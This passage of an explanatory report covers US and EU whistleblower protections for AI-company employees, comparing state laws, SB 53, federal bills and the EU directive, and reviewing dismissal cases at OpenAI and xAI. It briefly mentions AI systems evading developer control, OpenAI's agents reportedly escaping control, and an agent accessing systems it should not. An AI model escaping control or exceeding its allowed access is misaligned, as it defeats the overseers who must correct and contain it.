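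Before reporting to a public body, New York employees must normally try to alert a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if they reasonably believe that the company would destroy evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. The engineer probably could not use New York's law, because she works in San Francisco. If she could, she might well fit the last exception, since her company released the model after seeing the results.

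For decades, a federal statute has protected federal employees who reveal either a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as Chief Justice Roberts (2015) describes in *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean*. A government scientist who tests AI models can therefore have protection that the private engineer who built them lacks. However, a separate statute forbids officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authority.

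A danger does not have to threaten catastrophe to meet this test. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required that in cases brought by federal employees. The word "specific" is a greater obstacle for someone worried about superintelligence. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill, which uses the same words, would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. The engineer could name a model, a test result and the people at risk. An employee who believes some future system has a 10% chance of killing everyone could not be nearly as precise, however sincere and well informed.

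An employee whom no statute protects can still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt suggests that someone fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win such a case. The institute warns that the outcome depends so much on the court and the facts that even a lawyer may struggle to predict it.

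### Misleading investors

Securities law sometimes lets an employee report a safety concern as illegal conduct. Releasing a dangerous model may be lawful, but a company that misleads investors about the danger can commit securities fraud. Suppose a listed company states in its annual report that it never releases a model that has failed its biological tests, and an engineer there knows that it has just released one. She can report the false statement without showing that the release was illegal. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* lists false statements in public company filings among the matters people can report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

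Anthropic's stock-market listing therefore gave its staff a protection they had lacked. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, forbids retaliation against employees who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, it applies to companies that have registered their securities or must file regular reports with the SEC, and to subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. Anthropic's public filing in October 2026 probably did not bring it under the Act by itself, but the listing that followed did. OpenAI postponed its own listing, so its staff still lack this protection. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for years.

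An employee cannot sign away the Act's protections, and a company cannot use an agreement she signed on joining to force the dispute into private arbitration. She has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint. If she wins, she is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which gives her an argument for recovering lost stock as well as salary.

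Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that Sarbanes-Oxley may cover staff of listed companies with AI products if their report concerns fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. That does not protect every warning about a listed company. If a company has plainly told investors that its models could cause a catastrophe, an employee who repeats this has not exposed a fraud.

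A second law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers more generous terms to employees who report to the SEC. It lets them go straight to federal court, gives them at least six years to sue, and provides double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The man who brought the case had told only senior managers at his company (Vanatko, 2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*). About 80% of SEC whistleblower award recipients in 2016 had reported internally first, so many employees could lose their jobs before they qualified for Dodd-Frank's protection.

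If an OpenAI employee told only her manager that the company had misled investors, Dodd-Frank would not protect her because she had not gone to the SEC, and Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her because OpenAI is private. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code might still protect her, since securities fraud violates federal law.

The SEC also pays for useful information. Bullock and Arnold reported in 2025 that it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012, an average of about $5 million each. A senior AI researcher could lose more than that in unvested stock.

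The SEC's Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The rule, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In a case about a company's agreements with its investors, a federal judge interpreted the rule to protect "any individual", not just employees, according to Mondaq's *SEC and CFTC Step Up Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection in Confidentiality Agreements*. Because the rule is this broad, the whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 could invoke the SEC's rules even though OpenAI was private. But only the SEC can bring a case under Rule 21F-17, according to Practical Law's *SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*, so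 an employee cannot enforce the rule herself if the SEC does nothing.

### Authorities and journalists

The main laws that protect private employees from retaliation specify who can receive a report.

| Law | Who can receive a report | What the employee can win |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate | Up to $10,000 per violation, legal fees and other remedies |
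| New York Labor Law 740 | A public body or a supervisor | Reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay with interest and other losses |
| Dodd-Frank | The SEC | Double back pay with interest |

The table does not include journalists or social media users. Boeing dismissed two auditors who gave company information to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. The reporter had contacted them in 2007 about whether the company was complying with Sarbanes-Oxley. The auditors argued that a newspaper story might eventually cause information to reach Congress or regulators, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

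In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press. The Act would not protect an Anthropic employee who told a newspaper that the company had misled investors, even if every word was true.

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, took a similar risk and did much better. He learned that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling missions to save money, and he told an MSNBC reporter after a supervisor said that nothing could be done. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the agency reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story, according to Proskauer's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015). The agency later dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information.

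The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in MacLean's favour. The whistleblower statute for federal employees does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the court held that an agency's own regulations do not count as law for this purpose, as SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* explains. The main private-sector laws do not give AI employees a comparable right to go to the press.

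A good reason to favour official channels is that an agency can keep a secret while it investigates, whereas a newspaper's readers include the company's competitors and people who want to misuse the model. But an agency may, like MacLean's supervisors, lack the expertise or the will to act. An employee who has told the right official and seen no result gains no extra right under these statutes to tell the public.

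The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is a partial exception. It protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union, and the protection can extend to talking to the press. If several engineers complained publicly that too few people were monitoring AI agents at night and that those on duty were exhausted, they would have a reasonable claim to protection. An engineer who warned alone that a model could kill the public would have a weaker claim.

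This Act does not always protect criticism of a company's product either. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to do things such as hire, discipline or direct other staff. The senior insiders who know most about a company are therefore among the most likely to be excluded. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, for example, lead teams at Anthropic, so the Act might well not protect them.

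### Why public warnings stay general

If the engineer posts a general warning on X and adds that the new model gave a tester a workable plan for a weapon on the third attempt, she may reveal a trade secret and breach her confidentiality agreement. The added detail gives her no more protection, because she told the public rather than an agency. She therefore has a legal reason to leave out the part of her warning that outsiders could check.

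An employer can often dismiss an AI employee for a post it dislikes, even a purely general one. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. That might protect a call for new AI laws, but it is less clear whether it would protect a prediction of extinction. Jacob Coxon had already resigned, so he could be blunter than most of his former colleagues, but he still had to avoid revealing Anthropic's secrets.

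Insiders can be more specific when a company has already published the facts. Daniel Kokotajlo needed no inside information to criticise OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had published the dates in its account. Insiders can do this only for problems that a company has chosen, or been forced, to reveal.

Insiders can also speak at official hearings. Section 740 protects testimony to a public body that is investigating a substantial and specific danger, and public bodies include elected local ones such as the New York City Council. California voids contract terms that stop people from testifying about the other party's crimes or sexual harassment when a court or legislature calls on them. These protections have limits, but a witness answering a subpoena is in a much stronger position than someone who volunteers the same facts online. Alex Turner was under subpoena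 when he told the council about Google's internal dispute over its Pentagon contract.

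## What do the new AI laws and bills add?

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI employees who report a serious danger, even when their company has broken no law. A US Senate bill would give similar protection to many more workers across the country, but Congress has not passed it. The European Union instead extended its general whistleblower law to cover breaches of its AI Act.

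### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not use a contract to prevent a "covered employee" from making certain reports, or retaliate against one who makes them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who tests models for biological dangers fits this definition. A colleague who writes training code and happens to see her results probably does not, and neither does a contractor. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified either.

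A covered employee can report a danger that comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
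- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's employment law therefore now covers the insiders' central fear, loss of control. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial", so a general fear of superintelligence would probably not be enough, as with the danger tests in older laws. The single-incident requirement also fits poorly with Paul Christiano's fear that society will slowly become unable to function without AI.

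The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, similar to how researchers measure uplift. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee who objected to a lawful military use of a model could not rely on this part of SB 53, even if she thought that use might kill many people.

SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the Act's safety rules, which may prove more useful than the danger test. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a company's plan promises biological tests before staff use a new model, and an engineer discovers that the company skipped them. Skipping the tests would have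 been a broken promise in 2024, but it now violates state law, and she can report it without proving that anyone is in danger.

This also helps her colleagues, because Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, already protects any employee who reports a violation of a state statute. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. The colleague who writes training code could therefore report that the company had ignored its plan. He could not rely on either law if the company had fully followed a plan that was inadequate.

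### Reporting under SB 53

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The attorney general may forward her report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or a state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Her report is exempt from public records requests.

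SB 53's list does not include outside testers such as METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said talking to METR was part of his job. SB 53 would not have protected a conversation with METR on its own, but it could protect him if he had raised the same danger with a manager.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This would prevent the problem Anthropic's staff discussed in 2024, when a complaint about the chief executive might have gone to his sister on the board.

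Companies must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one every year and have staff acknowledge it. The statute requires this notice only for covered employees, although *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as a notice to all employees. People outside the safety teams may therefore never learn that they can report violations under the older law.

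### Proving retaliation in California

Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report. Sayidali and colleagues argue that when a company gives another reason, almost no one can prove retaliation, and that the remaining employees take this as a warning. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if the company had other motives. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

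Suppose the company points to missed deadlines, and the court thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her for those alone. The company would win this point under the usual civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. It would probably lose under SB 53, because a 60% chance is well below what "clear and convincing evidence" requires.

The employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order before the case is decided. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If it kept her in her job, her shares might keep vesting, which could matter more to her than several years' salary.

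SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins. It sets no fixed penalty or amount of damages for retaliation, but the employee can combine its remedies with those in other laws. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to its transparency rules, and only the attorney general can collect them.

### Criticism and use of SB 53

Critics complained that late amendments had narrowed SB 53's protections to a small group of safety staff. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel, the protection of internal reports and the workplace notices, but was critical of the protections overall. The drafters partly addressed the complaint by leaving section 1102.5 available to everyone else, which covers reports of lawbreaking. But that section does not help an employee outside the safety team who discovers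 a danger that is legal. The engineers who run a company's computers, for example, may be the first to notice that an AI agent has accessed a system it should not have.

No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower rules. Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI in September 2025 came too early for them to apply, since the Act came into force the following January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Employees may have made reports that the public doesn't know about, because the state keeps them confidential. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. That should give the first official indication of whether AI staff are using the law.

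### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for a company's revenue or the size of its models, and it would apply to a hospital's use of AI as well as to OpenAI's development of it.

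The bill would protect employees who report any of three things. The first is a violation of federal law connected with AI. The second is a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, even if it breaks no law. This provision closely matches William Saunders's warning about the theft of OpenAI's models. The third is a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

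The test of danger has no minimum number of deaths. A medical chatbot likely to kill ten patients could meet it but would fall below California's threshold. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers this the bill's most important feature because it protects people who cannot point to any broken law. But the bill refers to a failure to respond to the danger, not to the danger alone. If a company finds that its model is dangerous, restricts access to it and starts work on safeguards, an employee may have trouble arguing that the response was inappropriate. She would have a stronger case if she raised the problem and the company ignored her.

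A whistleblower could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. She would need only a reasonable belief, so she would still be protected if she made an honest mistake.

AIWI supports the bill but notes that it protects no one beyond employees and contractors. That could leave out the embedded evaluators whom Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit in September 2026. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, so an evaluator paid by a nonprofit would have no obvious claim against an AI company that ended their access.

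### What an employee could win under the federal bill

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. If she had earned $500,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, the bill would double her $750,000 in lost pay to $1.5 million. Some staff at frontier developers hold equity worth far more than that. For them, the clause on compensatory damages would matter more than the doubled pay, since they could use it to argue for recovering lost shares.

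Under the federal bill, an employee would first have to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury trial. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill proposes a six-year time limit, but that limit applies to going to court. The initial complaint would follow the procedures of an older law for aviation workers, which allows only 90 days, so an employee who waited a year might miss the deadline. The bill also uses the aviation law's burden of proof, which is essentially the same as California's.

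No contract could take these rights away, including an agreement that required her to go to arbitration first. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury, usually without a public hearing. AI companies could still ask staff to sign secrecy agreements, but neither those nor exit agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 could remove the bill's protection for a report to Congress. The bill would not stop a company from forbidding a former employee to criticise it in a newspaper.

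### Where the bill stands

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, not the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. In late September 2026, after the month's resignations and warnings, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on November 5.

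If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on January 3, 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and a clear majority in the House. Members of both houses have promised investigations of technology companies, and the bill's sponsors come equally from both parties. That improves its chances, but 56 votes are not enough to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

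### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, a 269-page discussion draft with provisions ranging from school courses to safety rules for frontier developers. Obernolte also backs Grassley's bill, and section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) copies much of that bill's wording. The draft has the same list of recipients and protects contractors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the same main remedies, including double back pay.

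The draft of section 113 seems to protect more disclosures than the summary describes. The summary says it protects people who report "a violation of federal AI law", which would exclude a danger that was legal. The draft also protects any other lawful disclosure of a kind that the whistleblower statute for federal employees covers, and that statute includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court would have to decide how a rule written for government staff applies to a private company. Unlike Grassley's bill, section 113 does not mention security weaknesses separately, so an employee with Saunders's concern would have to show that it falls into another protected category.

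The draft would have given this protection, but for three years it would also have overridden, or pre-empted, state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) called this "federalizing" those laws, because the draft would set national standards on the same subjects. The draft exempted general labour laws, so section 1102.5 would have survived.

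This exchange could have helped or hurt a safety engineer in San Francisco. She would have gained double back pay and a clear right to report concerns to a member of Congress. But she would have lost SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, with its monthly updates, if the courts held that the draft displaced that law's employment rules as well as its safety rules. SB 53 does not protect contractors, so the exchange could only have helped them.

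### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills because it would have had to pass through up to eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan covers all nine sections of the bill, and none concerns whistleblowers.

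This omission is strange because the bill would create officials who need inside information. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers and have to refer such a risk to the secretary within 72 hours. The bill would not protect an employee who told those assessors that the company had misled them.

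A whistleblower in California might get some protection indirectly from the federal bill. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal official, and it defines those incidents more broadly than California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill would also count an AI system escaping control without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Hiding such an escape would then violate federal law, and section 1102.5 already protects Californians who report violations of federal law.

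Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. This restriction has no end date. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at laws such as SB 53, but SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive because the section refers to disclosures and reports "by a developer", not by an employee.

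It would protect less, though. One of its two parts covers reports that a company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, employees could no longer report breaches of them, and only the state's danger test would remain. The new federal rules might fill the gap, since employees could report breaches of those under section 1102.5.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which should leave California free to keep or even strengthen its whistleblower rules. It would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Employees could then cite a specific legal duty if their company concealed how far its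 AI was building its own successors.

### The European rules

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets out what member countries' own laws must achieve, so the details differ by country. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of that Act. Before then, staff could rely on the directive only if the problem they reported fell under a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

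The directive protects many more people than the American laws. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues who help someone report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. If the company punishes them afterwards, it must prove it had a justified reason. No contract can remove these rights, and disclosing a trade secret is lawful when a person reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal the breach.

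The directive does not separately protect people who report a danger, but its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a company that designed its tests to miss a danger might be in breach even if it had completed all the required paperwork.

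Employees can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Someone in San Francisco can also send a report, but if her employer then dismissed her, she would have to rely mainly on American law, because European countries wrote their protections for people in their own labour markets.

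The directive also does something that none of the American laws and bills does for employees of private AI companies. It protects disclosure to the public, including through the press, in these circumstances:

- An authority has received the report and has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
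- The person reasonably believes that going to the authority would lead to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach properly, perhaps because it is colluding with the company.

An AI company can replace a model within three months. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. So an employee worried about a particular model would often need to rely on the exception for imminent or irreversible danger, and she would risk a court later deciding that the danger was not serious enough.

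### One engineer and four conversations

An example shows how these rules differ. An engineer in San Francisco tests her company's new, unreleased model. She concludes that it could give someone with little training expert-level help in making a biological weapon that might kill thousands. Staff already use the model internally, and she thinks it is poorly protected against theft. The company has followed its published safety plan and made no false statements, so it has broken no law. She tells her manager, then California's attorney general, then a US senator, then a journalist.

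The table shows whether each law would probably protect her if the company dismissed her for each conversation. The answers in the European row are for the same job in Dublin. Courts have not yet tested most of these answers.

| Law or proposal | Manager | State attorney general | US senator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5, in force | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, in force | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
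| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act, draft only | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | No | No | No | No |
| EU directive, in force | If she reasonably suspects a breach | No, but the AI Office or a national authority would qualify on the same condition | No | If she reasonably suspects a breach and meets a condition for going public |

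SB 53 makes a difference as soon as she talks to her manager. Section 1102.5 does not help her because she has no violation to report, but SB 53 does because she is responsible for assessing the risk and the Act covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. She should keep evidence that the model's help was expert-level, because her belief that the model posed a catastrophic risk would be harder to defend if it had only slightly improved a novice's chances.

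Under Grassley's bill, the poor protection against theft would be enough by itself. Her report about biology would depend more on how the company responded. She might have no failure to report if her manager said the company would restrict the model that afternoon, but if he told her to stop asking, she would have a much stronger case when she went to someone else.

SB 53 names the attorney general as a recipient of reports, so she can go there without telling her manager first. Grassley's bill would probably protect that report too, since a state attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency, although by "attorney general" the bill seems to mean the US attorney general. She should still be careful with technical details, because the federal immunity for giving trade secrets to officials covers only suspected violations of law, and she does not suspect one. SB 53 forbids the company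 to enforce a contract that prevents her report, but it does not mention lawsuits over trade secrets. She could describe her test result and how dangerous it was without explaining how the model works.

California law is less clear about disclosures to the senator. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term. A court might read it to include members of Congress, or limit it to agencies that can investigate and enforce the law. If SB 53 were her only protection, she would be safer asking the attorney general to forward her report to the federal government. Grassley's bill would remove the doubt by naming members of Congress, but it would not cover a state senator who asked her the same questions informally.

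In Dublin, her problem would instead be that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If the company had no plans to sell this one, she might have no breach to suspect, and the directive would then not protect any of her four conversations. She would be better placed if the company had already released a version of the model in Europe and her tests showed that the company had failed to deal with a risk there.

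Speaking to the journalist could also weaken the protection the employee had earned by speaking to the others. If the company dismissed her a week after the article appeared, and she sued under SB 53 over her report to the attorney general, she might well show that the report had contributed to the decision. But the company could respond that she had also passed confidential test results to a newspaper, and it might be able to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for that alone.

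## How have companies treated employees who raised concerns?

Five former employees of OpenAI and xAI say their companies dismissed them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI denies this in its four cases, and xAI does not seem to have given its side publicly. No court appears to have ruled on any of the five cases, so most of the evidence comes from the parties themselves.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

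Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote in an internal memo that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or main research secrets. By his account, the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI had what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were angry with him, and human resources gave him an official warning. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports this account, which he gave in a podcast interview in June 2024.

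OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, several months after the warning, over a different document. He had written about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would need, and had asked three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he said, according to NDTV. He says that he had removed anything sensitive and that OpenAI staff often consulted outsiders in this way. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything the human brain can do) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable when it announced a goal of solving alignment within four years.

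He told his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that OpenAI treated the memo and the document as separate matters. By his account, though, the earlier warning over the memo was why the company fired him over the document instead of warning him again.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his concerns, and that "this did not lead to his separation" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report carried by The Star, 2024). Nobody has published the memo, the warning or any record of the meeting at which OpenAI dismissed him, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

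The same report shows that OpenAI did have a serious breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, though not the models themselves. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times linked this breach to Aschenbrenner's memo. But according to CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened after he had written the memo. Either he meant a different breach or one side has its dates wrong.

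OpenAI may also have had a motive unrelated to security. Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing when the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding Altman's return. But OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking at about the same time, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that both dismissals followed an internal investigation. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissals for the technology news site The Information, could not establish what either man had leaked.

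Aschenbrenner does not seem to have sued. OpenAI dismissed him just before his first shares would have vested, but offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed its exit agreement. He declined. He told Patel that the company had "no obligation to keep me on staff", and that it could reasonably have let him go because they no longer agreed. California law in 2024 probably would not have helped him much, since he had complained about weak security rather than a crime.

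Two months after he was dismissed, he published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI, which he then used as the investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). An employee with fewer admirers and less money might have found it much harder to recover from the same dismissal.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim appears to be the only one of the five who has gone to court. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in California on June 9. The complaint describes his dismissal in great detail, but it contains only his allegations. SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026.

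Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. The company promoted him that December, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba. The same month he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety work had too little money and too few people. In 2025 he warned that Grok might help people make weapons and that it treated racial groups differently.

That July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code, but according to the complaint, the cause was clumsy instructions that xAI had added to counteract a bias without fixing it. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August he wrote a report on discrimination in the model and sent it to the legal department. He later presented his findings to Elon Musk.

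On Friday, September 12, 2025, Kim gave Musk another update. According to the complaint, Musk said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models, and Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks were planning a demonstration for the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him.

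Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there were no grounds for the dismissal. He called Kim back that night and said he had argued with Ba again and Ba had kept changing his reason. If Hendrycks testifies to this, it could be some of Kim's best evidence, because a manager with a genuine reason can usually stick to it. But Hendrycks is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim as its president a week before the lawsuit.

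Kim makes five legal claims:

- xAI retaliated against him for reporting suspected lawbreaking, contrary to section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.
- The same conduct violated section 98.6, which also protects people who make those reports.
- The dismissal was wrongful because it went against California's public policy.
- Breaking labour law gave xAI an unfair advantage over competitors that obey it.
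- xAI acted in bad faith under his employment contract, because it fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

Kim's Labor Code claims depend on which laws he thought xAI was breaking. He cites a federal statute on weapons instructions, but it applies only if the person giving the instructions knows that the recipient plans a violent crime, which would be hard to show for a chatbot that talks to strangers. He also cites a California provision that no group "should be discriminated against" in the development of AI. xAI could reply that this is a statement of aims and not a rule that a company can break. He also makes a more conventional consumer-protection argument, that xAI misled customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. For his retaliation claim, it is enough that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI had broken one of these laws.

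The complaint alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba defied him. By this account, Kim was carrying out the company's own policy. xAI could argue that it had little reason to punish Kim for findings that Musk had just heard and discussed with him. Kim messaged Musk on the night of his dismissal to ask for his job back, and Musk did not answer.

The timing also favours Kim, though Ba might say he thought the project was failing and wanted to stop it before it took up the leaders' time. Some of this should be easy to check, since xAI ought to have a copy of the August report and the court can order the company to hand over messages about the dismissal. Ba's private remarks to Kim will be harder to prove.

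xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when Kim sued, The Spokesman-Review reported, and no news outlet seems to have covered an answer from them or a ruling by early December 2026.

A case like this can take years. SpaceX fired eight engineers in 2022 after they circulated a letter criticising Musk's sexual posts on social media, and it openly cited the letter as its reason for firing four of them. They sued in June 2024. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court decided only that they could stay in court instead of going to private arbitration, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. The court relied on a 2022 law about sexual harassment claims. Kim has made no such claim, so the ruling would not help him if he signed an arbitration agreement with xAI.

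### Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang

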